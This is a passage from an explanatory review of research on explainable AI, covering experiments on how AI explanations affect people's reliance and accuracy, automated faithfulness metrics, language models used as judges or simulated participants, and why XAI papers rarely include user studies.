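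The original test result was doubtful. The paper gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for correction rates and overall accuracy, which suggests that one result was mistakenly copied over the other. The test also included a sixth "group" with no new people. It was a calculation of how accurate the answers would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever the model strongly preferred one option, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. This policy reached 69.5% accuracy, but it reused the answers of students who had seen probabilities, so the revised paper treats it only as a benchmark.

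### Following the AI whether it is right or wrong

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have more effect. Marusich and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 320 people recruited online. Some predicted whether a student would pass a course, and others whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, they learned whether they had been right.

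The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four versions. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the effect weakened when the text was written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

Relying more on the AI did not improve accuracy, although the AI was right more often than not. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because participants with explanations also accepted more of its wrong predictions, and in some cases this increase was larger than the increase for right ones. They had been better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, even though timing began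 only after the whole text had appeared.

Mishra and colleagues did find a small benefit. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the participants advice based on the photographs and technical details. Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the rest also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone. Some people in each half also received written explanations.

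| | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% | +2.1 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 63.1% | 66.9% | +3.8 points |

The percentages in the table are the share of final decisions that were correct, so they measure accuracy, although Mishra and colleagues call them appropriate reliance. The average gain of 2.9 percentage points is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned and borderline on the stricter two-sided test. This result doesn't contradict the persuasion experiment, which could easily have missed a difference of this size.

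The gain came from participants following the AI more often. Those with explanations accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was right for 75% of the car listings, so participants would have done better by accepting all of it. When they departed from the AI's advice, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one more than two-thirds of the time on average.

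The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback, because people who could see that the photographs and the details led to the same verdict rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, instead of 37.5%. They also accepted 80.0% of the right advice, instead of 70.8%. They treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference to what people did.

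### Lay people and doctors

The skin-disease study tested how much these effects depend on expertise. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the detailed results.

In its first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12. Its help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy from working without the AI, in percentage points:

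| Added to the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the AI's answer alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences among the four groups could be due to chance, but the extra harm from text explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

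Participants also had trouble judging the quality of the text. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, even poorly rated text led people to the AI's answer more effectively than poor heatmaps or poorly matched photographs did. Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options or any information about the patient. Without AI, 11.5% of their first choices were correct, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the AI's answer and confidence gained 25.8 points, while those who also read the language model's text gained 17.7. On average, clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, as Zewe writes, but the difference between the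 two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it's weak evidence that the text lowered physicians' accuracy.

The news story also says that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians, and the preprint describes them as resilient. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy, but physicians who name the right disease only about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

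Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they were correct only on cases where the AI was also correct, and found a higher share of them among the students. This comparison has a similar weakness, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but names another wrong disease still counts as deferential. Students know less about skin disease, so more of them would count as deferential even if they rejected bad advice just as often. A better measure would be how often each group adopted the AI's wrong answer.

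The text did help the physicians sense which diagnoses to doubt. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better with it than without AI. For lay people, the text had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong. The timing of the advice may matter too. When physicians saw the AI's advice and the text before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher than when they diagnosed first.

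### The size of the effect

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also suggest that the average benefit of explanations is small. One from 2022 by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by both Mishra and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of the AI's prediction.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two performed better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. This is a small effect by the usual convention, and it covers AI assistance both with and without explanations.

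The newer experiments allow a more direct comparison. The table shows how accuracy changed when researchers added a language model's written explanation to the AI's answer. The first row also includes the heatmaps, which the same students saw for half their puzzles.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in accuracy | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in stages | Students | −1.0 point | No |
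| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in groups | Students | +3.5 points | No |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | Lay people | +2.9 points | Barely |
| Xu and colleagues, moles and melanoma | Lay people | +2.9 points | No |
| Xu and colleagues, skin diseases | Physicians | −8.1 points | No |
| Cohen and colleagues, law school questions | Students | +24.0 points | Yes |

The persuasion experiment is not in the table because its researchers reported only that accuracy did not differ significantly. Averaging the rows would be misleading because the tasks and the AI's accuracy varied so much. But five of the six results are close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from it, and the sixth is far larger than the rest.

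### Explanations that people can check

The exception used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Each question presents a short argument and asks about its logic. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students, in four groups, ten of these questions along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were right. The language model's explanations covered each of the four answer options in a sentence or two. Another group read explanations based on a commercial study guide.

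| Added to the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, while the groups given explanations in the puzzle, used-car and skin experiments did not outperform their AI. The accuracy gain is too large to be chance. The rise in corrections is less certain, because the paper again reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy.

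A likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to judge the explanation. If the AI rejects an option because the argument never mentions cost, a student can reread the argument to check. Explanations of all four options also give her a case for each rival answer, which helps when the AI has picked the wrong one. In the visual puzzles, she would have to turn a verbal description back into shapes and rotations before she could test it. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their used-car explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave buyers no new evidence about the car. They cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations are most useful when people can use them to check an answer.

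The experiments do not prove that checking made the difference. The LSAT experiment also used a newer language model than the one used for the puzzles, and each group had only 20 students. The explanations may also have helped without revealing how the AI worked. A good tutor's notes on the four options might have helped just as much, even if they were unrelated to the AI's choice. A stronger test would keep the questions and the AI's answers the same and vary only whether people could check the reasons.

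People who can check part of an explanation may still miss the AI's mistake. In one case from the dermatology study, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The written explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Anyone could confirm this from the photograph, but a lay person would not know that harmless moles can be uneven too, so checking the detail would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. To catch the mistake, people needed enough medical knowledge to judge whether the detail supported the diagnosis.

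Explanations can help people with relevant expertise. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, a significant difference. But the more experienced dermatologists did not gain more than their colleagues, so extra expertise may not matter beyond a certain level.

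Showing the AI's probabilities is a simpler way to help people decide when to doubt it, but it works only if the AI gives its answers lower probabilities when they are wrong. In the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students a reason to check its answer. On the LSAT questions, it often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer.

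Explanations are therefore most likely to improve decisions when people can check the reasons against something they can see or already know, and can tell whether those reasons justify the answer. When they can't, a fluent explanation may only make them more confident or more willing to agree. The woman in the loan example could compare the $35,000 of debt in the table with her bank statements and discover that the lender had the wrong figure. But she couldn't tell from the table whether $1,000 of debt should lower an applicant's score by a point.

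## Whether metrics or language models can replace human participants

Experiments on people are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to score explanations without participants. Automated metrics check an explanation against the model it explains, while large language models can rate explanations or take a participant's place in an experiment. These substitutes can help a team discard weak explanations, but none has predicted human results reliably enough to replace a user study.

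### How a deletion test works

Researchers test faithfulness more often than any other property. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 56% claimed to test it, about five times the share that included a user study.

A common method is the deletion test. A program removes the feature that the explanation ranks as most important, reruns the model and records how far the output falls. It then removes the next feature, and so on. If the ranking is right, the first few removals cause most of the fall.

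In a hypothetical example, a fraud model scores a payment at 900 out of 1,000. Explanation A ranks the delivery address first, the amount second and the country third, while explanation B ranks them in reverse. The program removes each feature by replacing its value with that of a typical payment.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 900 | 900 |
| After the first removal | 600 (address) | 750 (country) |
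| After the second removal | 350 (amount) | 500 (amount) |
| After the third removal | 200 (country) | 200 (address) |
| Average fall | 517 | 417 |

Explanation A does better. A random order would produce an average fall of 467, so B is worse than guessing. The test shows that the model's score for this payment depends more on the address than on the country, and an explanation that reversed them would mislead even a careful analyst.

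But the test uses only the order of the features. Explanation A would still get 517 if it exaggerated the effect of the address tenfold or coloured the address green, as evidence against fraud. The test also doesn't measure whether an analyst would understand the explanation or know what to do with it.

The result also depends on how the program removes a feature. In a photograph, it might cover the important pixels with grey, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may react to the grey patch itself. One variant retrains the network after each removal, but it then measures the retrained networks instead of the one people will use. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) add in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the test favours explanation methods that use the same kind of replacement internally.

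### Whether people understand faithful explanations better

Early comparisons found little connection between these metrics and human performance. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automated scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. Colin and colleagues had 1,150 people study a classifier's decisions and then predict new ones. None of the faithfulness metrics predicted which heatmaps would help. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the more faithful methods tended to help people less on two of the three sets of images.

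Those studies compared different explanation methods, whose heatmaps also differed in complexity and appearance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the correctness of the explanation. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Each line contained a hidden peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size, and a heatmap marked where to look. The researchers varied correctness by sliding the heatmap sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch.

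The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was. Participants could not use knowledge of the subject, and the heatmap's position did not reveal the class. Each person saw only one level of correctness, first on 20 training lines followed by the right answers and then on 20 test lines without them.

| Correctness | People | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
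|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It barely changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping.

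The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, because guessing gives 50%. The group at 70% correctness already scored within five points of that, so the group at 55% could hardly have scored much lower. The successive falls of 6.6, 8.1 and 1.9 points would also fit a steady decline that stops when people are only guessing.

The comparison between 85% and 100%, which matters most for choosing between good methods, was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points, a study would need about 160 people per group, three times as many as this one had. It is also unclear where real explanation methods fall on this scale, because a deletion test does not measure overlap with a known region.

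Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or may have struggled to put it into words. No group worked without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading.

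Participants' ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. They rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Averaged over the four groups, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24. The correlations reached 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct and were mostly close to zero otherwise. At 55% correctness, 37% of participants agreed that they understood the AI, although the group's accuracy was close to chance.

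### Language models as judges

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to their performance, so even a language model that reproduced those ratings perfectly could not replace a test of people's understanding or decisions.

Two studies from September 2026 measured how closely language models' ratings match people's. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability. The model took the roles of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. For comparison, 48 people recruited online rated six explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer.

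The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, each rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average human and model ratings. The human and model averages had a rank correlation of 0.693, where 1 means both put the items in the same order. They differed by 0.87 points on average.

That correlation is weak evidence that the model can pick the better explanation. If people and the model both rate every explanation as clearer than it is actionable, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best. Choosing an explanation requires agreement within each quality. That agreement ranged from a perfect match for simplicity to a correlation of −0.894 for actionability, where the model nearly reversed people's order. With only four explanations per quality, neither result is reliable. The study also had no separate groups of real managers or data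 scientists to compare with the roles the model played.

The ratings for faithfulness are the least convincing. GPT-5.4 could not run the model it was judging, but its instructions named the explanation method, so its ratings may have reflected information about SHAP or LIME in its training data. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings, which had almost no correlation with the results of a deletion test (−0.127). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the framework alongside human evaluation.

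The other study, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations of film recommendations. A language model wrote 18 versions of the explanation for each of 989 recommendations, and 14 language models rated every explanation on six qualities, from 1 to 5. A group of 216 people rated a sample of 100 explanations from five of the versions.

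Grok, the model closest to the human ratings, had a rank correlation of 0.409 with them, so it put roughly 70% of pairs in the same order as people did. It scored 0.446 on a measure of agreement for which researchers usually want at least 0.67. People agreed even less with one another, so a model used as a judge can at best predict their average rating.

The averages for the five versions show how useful the models would have been for choosing one:

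| What the writer of the explanation was given | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| A lay reader and the goal of transparency | 3.63 (1st) | 3.55 (2nd) |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 (2nd) | 3.54 (3rd) |
| A lay reader and the viewing history | 3.50 (3rd) | 3.47 (4th) |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 (4th) | 3.58 (1st) |
| The recommender's actual reason | 3.12 (5th) | 2.61 (5th) |

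The models agreed with people on seven of the ten possible pairs. Four of those seven involve the last version, which both the models and people rated poorly. Among the other four versions, the models agreed with people on three of the six pairs, which is what guessing would achieve on average. But the human averages for these versions were close, so another group of people might also have ranked them differently.

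Of the five versions, only the one ranked last was based on the recommender's actual reason. People's favourite came from a writer that was given neither that reason nor the user's tastes and made up plausible ones. A judge that matched people perfectly would therefore have chosen an invented explanation. Participants were rating recommendations for somebody else, which made inventions harder to spot, but Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably detect false content. They suggest using models to narrow down the options before a human study and checking the facts separately.

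### Language models as participants

Researchers can also have a language model do the participant's task and measure its performance instead of its opinion. Before today's chatbots, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposed simulating users with algorithms, partly to find out why explanation methods fail.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley reported the broadest test so far. They adapted five published user studies, ran them on 14 language models, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

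| What the original participants did | Compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Said how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Learned to make predictions about blood alcohol | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Classified people in census data with AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improved a medical model by changing its training data | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Rated advice on how to reverse a loan refusal | Many plans | 0.51 |

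The overall average correlation was 0.65. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88, and Google's Gemma 3 27B did worst at 0.31. The models clearly capture something about how people respond, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and half of those have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct order, so a random order has a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.5 in any one of those studies.

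The order of the conditions in the human results may also be uncertain. In the blood alcohol study, people averaged 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, close enough that a repeat might change the order. Kenny and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the human order were certain. They also replaced the alcohol data with made-up data because the models had probably learned the real formula in training. They left a text-sorting task out of the main analysis because the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their results.

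Kenny and colleagues also work out when a simulated ranking will be right. A model can be wrong about how well people will do and still rank two explanations correctly, provided its errors are similar for both. If people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, and the model overestimates these scores by 10 and 13 points, it predicts 80% and 73%, in the right order. But if people score 62% and 60%, the same errors give 72% and 73%, and the model ranks the worse explanation higher. Running the model more times would not help, because more runs would only measure the same mistaken prediction more precisely.

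Simulated participants are therefore most reliable when the difference between explanations is large enough for a small human study to detect. They are less reliable on differences of two or three percentage points, where they would save the most money because detecting such differences takes thousands of human decisions. This is a serious limitation, since most of the recent experiments on AI advice found differences of about that size or smaller.

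A simulated participant may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a forward simulation task and found that they could often predict a classifier's output by classifying the texts themselves. The classifiers sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession, and the researchers chose test cases so that each classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true category would therefore score 50%. Given only the task description and the category names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they were making many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

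Even the content of the explanation could make little difference to the simulator's score. For one set of biographies, one explanation method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another method used "scholarship" and "professor". The simulator's average score was 71.2% with either method.

*ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper led by Poché, replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1" to try to make simulators use the explanations. The new study shows that an "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test, much like a placebo in a human experiment. The study used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning. Larger ones may make better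 use of explanations, but they may also be better at solving the task without them.

Tests outside XAI have also been discouraging. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared language models with 3,431 people in 12 user-experience studies from real organisations. Giving the models different personas or having them reason step by step did not make them more humanlike in any important way. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found that simulated participants could reproduce the response rates of a pilot study. This helps in planning a trial but adds no information beyond what the pilot provided.

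### When a substitute is justified

The best argument for substitutes is that they can evaluate far more explanations than people can. The 14 language models in the film study rated nearly 18,000 explanations, while the people rated 100. A designer with 18 drafts can't test them all on people, and using a language model to choose five may be better than choosing by instinct. Deletion tests and simulations are also easy to repeat whenever the model or the explanation changes.

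How much money is saved by replacing participants depends on who they are. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, or £600 in total before fees, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. At those prices, replacing lay participants saves little. Replacing doctors or fraud analysts would save far more, but there is less evidence that language models can imitate them. Among the three-condition studies in Kenny and colleagues' test, the one with healthcare professionals had the lowest average correlation, and two of Anthropic's Claude models mostly reversed the order of its conditions.

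Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat a metric's usefulness as a hypothesis and show that the metric predicts how well people do on a specific task before relying on it for that task. They call this task-grounded objective evaluation. They developed the idea for automated metrics, but it applies equally to language models. They regard a metric that passes this test as a cheaper complement to human studies, not a full replacement.

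For the fraud tool, this would mean testing several explanations on analysts and measuring the money lost to wrong decisions. The team would then check whether the deletion test or the simulated analysts ranked the explanations in the same order. Three explanations are too few, since a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching exactly. With five, the chance falls to one in 120. The set should include a placebo and some explanations of similar quality, because a substitute that can only distinguish terrible explanations from the rest won't help with the final choice.

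The substitute should also beat simpler predictors. In the film study, the length of an explanation correlated with people's ratings at 0.458, so a language model is worth using only if it predicts ratings better than a word count does. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* recommends recording the predictions before a trial begins and judging them by whether they match the intervention's actual effect, rather than by how human the answers look. The fraud team could do the same with the next explanation it tests on analysts.

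A substitute that passes is validated only for the task and users tested. The team would need to check it again if less experienced analysts started using the tool, or if designers began tuning explanations to raise the score, since they might find a loophole like the one with the category labels. Checking a substitute takes several user studies, so it is worthwhile only for a team that expects to compare many more explanations on the same task. A merchant choosing between two displays would do better to test both on its analysts.

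## Why researchers skip user studies and what could change that

Most researchers who propose explanation methods don't run user studies, even though cheaper substitutes cannot yet replace them. The likely reasons are cost, the difficulty of finding experts, conferences that reward new methods, and a belief that a short explanation in plain language is obviously clear. The evidence for these reasons is thin. Suh and colleagues inferred their reasons from the papers they read, Moshkovitz and colleagues describe theirs as anecdotal, and neither team asked researchers why they had left out a user study.

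### Cost, habit and obviousness

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they cost more and take longer than other experiments. Lay participants cost little, so time is probably the bigger obstacle in studies that use them. A team has to design the task, write the instructions, find participants and often get ethical approval, none of which a deletion test requires. Even Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire went through a review board at Harvard.

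Experts cost more to recruit than laypeople and are harder to find. Doctors who helped design a display are easy to reach, but they already know what it means. The difficulty of recruiting experts can explain why a paper doesn't include a test on radiologists, but it doesn't explain the lack of any user study.

Publishing habits probably matter too. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 77% proposed a new method and 76% claimed some practical benefit, such as helping people debug a model. Only 11% included a user study, and the share ranged from 9% to 11% across the six conference meetings they covered. In two 2025 conferences from neighbouring fields, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), they found user studies in 19% and 20% of the XAI papers. Recruiting participants costs the same whichever conference a paper goes to, so if the difference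 is real, it would suggest that habits matter as well as cost. But those two percentages appear to be based on only 26 and 56 papers.

Other researchers see no need for a user study. Suh and colleagues found that many papers without one implied, or even stated, that the explanation was "intuitively obvious" because it was concise or in natural language. They consider both properties a reasonable starting point but point out that even a short text in a reader's own language can be confusing.

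Research on how forensic scientists explain evidence to juries, cited in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), offers some support for this. Most types of explanation in that research were misleading or easy to confuse, even though the scientists were explaining their own field to people who spoke the same language.

### What users of explanation methods reported

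Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. They asked each person about a recent project, including how that person had checked that the explanations were correct. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Check | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
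| Used a quantitative metric | 12 (35.3%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| None, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 (14.7%) |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 3 (8.8%) |

Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. These problems would remain even if user studies were free. People would still need to know what a good explanation should achieve before they could choose what to measure.

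The 11.8% may underestimate how many people run user studies, because the question was about correctness. A user study mainly shows whether people understand or benefit from an explanation, so someone who had run one for that purpose might not have mentioned it. Nine other people answered the same question, but the researchers analysed them separately because they used only interpretable models. Three of the nine reported a user study, and Moshkovitz and colleagues think some of the nine took the question to be about usefulness.

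The survey is also small, and its 34 respondents were not a random sample. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from 5% to 27% for the share who run user studies and from 29% to 61% for the share who don't know how to check quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Twenty-six of the 34 said the method had helped moderately or significantly, and one said it had not helped at all. It is unclear whether this bias would raise or lower the share who run user studies. Twenty-four respondents worked in academia and six in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about companies.

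The answers also suggest that testing a method does little for its popularity. Eighteen people chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. A developer who wants more users might do better to spend time on documentation than on a user study.

### Are the objections to testing sound?

Suh and colleagues reply that benchmark datasets are also biased and unrepresentative. This is a good answer to anyone who would dismiss a user study for its imperfect sample but trust an accuracy score from ImageNet.

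The example of ImageNet is a weaker answer to complaints about effort. ImageNet took a long time to collect, but thousands of teams could then use it with almost no extra work, whereas each new explanation needs new responses from people. Moshkovitz and colleagues list an "ImageNet" for XAI among the field's open problems. Such a dataset could standardise the models, tasks and questions, which would save some work and make studies easier to compare, but researchers would still have to collect responses to each new explanation.

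The comparison with drug trials works better if it includes the early stages. Drug developers start with small trials and run larger ones if the results are good. Similarly, a first paper on an explanation method might include a faithfulness test and a small study with lay people. A trial with doctors would follow only if a hospital wanted to use the method.

Some researchers would put off even the small study. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that XAI might advance as deep learning did, through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, while XAI has no comparable signal. The 34 people they surveyed had used 40 different methods between them. Without some early evidence from people, researchers have little basis for choosing which of those methods to develop.

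One successful test also can't settle for good whether an explanation method works. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and the success of an explanation method depends at least as much on how it is used. For example, SHAP made no detectable difference to the fraud analysts, but it helped other people understand a model once its numbers were turned into a story.

A reasonable rule would require developers to test a method on at least one realistic task before claiming that it helps people. Anyone who then wants to use it for a new kind of decision or reader would have to test it again. The agronomist who runs SHAP for her own research would not need a study, but a company that turned her model into an app for farmers would need one.

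### Reviewers, a checklist and collaboration

Because reviewers help decide what gets published, they can put direct pressure on authors, as Suh and colleagues want. But if they only demanded a user study, authors could satisfy them by asking three colleagues whether the method is explainable. Reviewers would do better to demand evidence that matches the claim. Authors who don't want to run a study could then remove the claim that people will understand the explanation, which requires no extra research.

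Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist that would give reviewers something more specific to ask for. The table applies it to an imaginary paper on the fraud tool.

| Point | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | The explanation is the smallest change to a payment that would reverse the decision | The explanation consists of "human-understandable concepts", with no definition of a concept |
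| Falsifiable claim | Analysts will miss fewer frauds | The method is transparent by nature |
| Faithfulness | Several tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour | A heatmap looks convincing |
| Application | Analysts will use it to review flagged payments | It "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Analysts try it on real payments | The paper reports only automated metrics |

They don't expect one paper to satisfy every point, but they cite earlier work to show that each is achievable. The first two would improve papers even without a user study. The fifth has a possible loophole, because it lets researchers use a metric validated for the same task when a test with people in the real setting isn't possible. Few metrics meet that condition, so the point will change little if reviewers accept any metric that authors describe as validated.

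The checklist is also only a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it changes what authors do. It would probably have more effect if conferences treated good evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which Moshkovitz and colleagues also recommend. At present, researchers have more reason to invent another method than to test an existing one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want machine-learning researchers to work with specialists in human-computer interaction, who run user studies more often. This would help researchers who don't know how to test an explanation. For example, the specialists could choose between interviews and a controlled experiment, and notice when a question measures satisfaction instead of understanding.

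Specialists could also improve the tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that human-computer interaction researchers have long treated explanation and control as connected, because people get frustrated when they can see a problem but can't correct it. Some of the cybersecurity analysts at Lincoln Laboratory had expected the highlighted words to retrain the network. A specialist might have anticipated this and either built a way to send corrections or made clear that there wasn't one.

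But collaboration doesn't make participants cheaper, and specialists have little reason to join a project if reviewers ignore their part of it. Changing what reviewers reward therefore looks like the most important of these remedies.

### Certifying the system instead

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to build trust by giving end users post-hoc explanations of black boxes. They propose that experts in each field test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the ones that perform well. The public would rely on the experts' judgment.

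Like Suh and colleagues, Afroogh and colleagues compare AI to medicine. People have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, even though scientists don't fully understand how. Afroogh and colleagues therefore want a trial of the AI system and would do without the explanation, whereas Suh and colleagues want a trial of the explanation.

Afroogh and colleagues would keep much of today's research under other names. Developers would still use tools such as SHAP and LIME to find faults in models, but would not present the results as reasons for a decision. Professionals would adapt guidance to particular groups. For example, a child development specialist might turn an AI system's verified output into advice suitable for children. Afroogh and colleagues also call for research into when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge.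 Their criticism does not apply to models that people can read directly.

Part of their case is a logical argument about explanations that use a simpler model to stand in for a black box. If the simpler model matches the black box completely, people can already understand the black box and don't need an explanation. If it doesn't match, they need a third model to explain the difference, then a fourth, and so on.

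The first half resembles Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary. The second half is less convincing, because a partial explanation such as the loan table can still be useful. Researchers can also run a stand-in and the original model on the same cases to measure how often they agree, without a third model.

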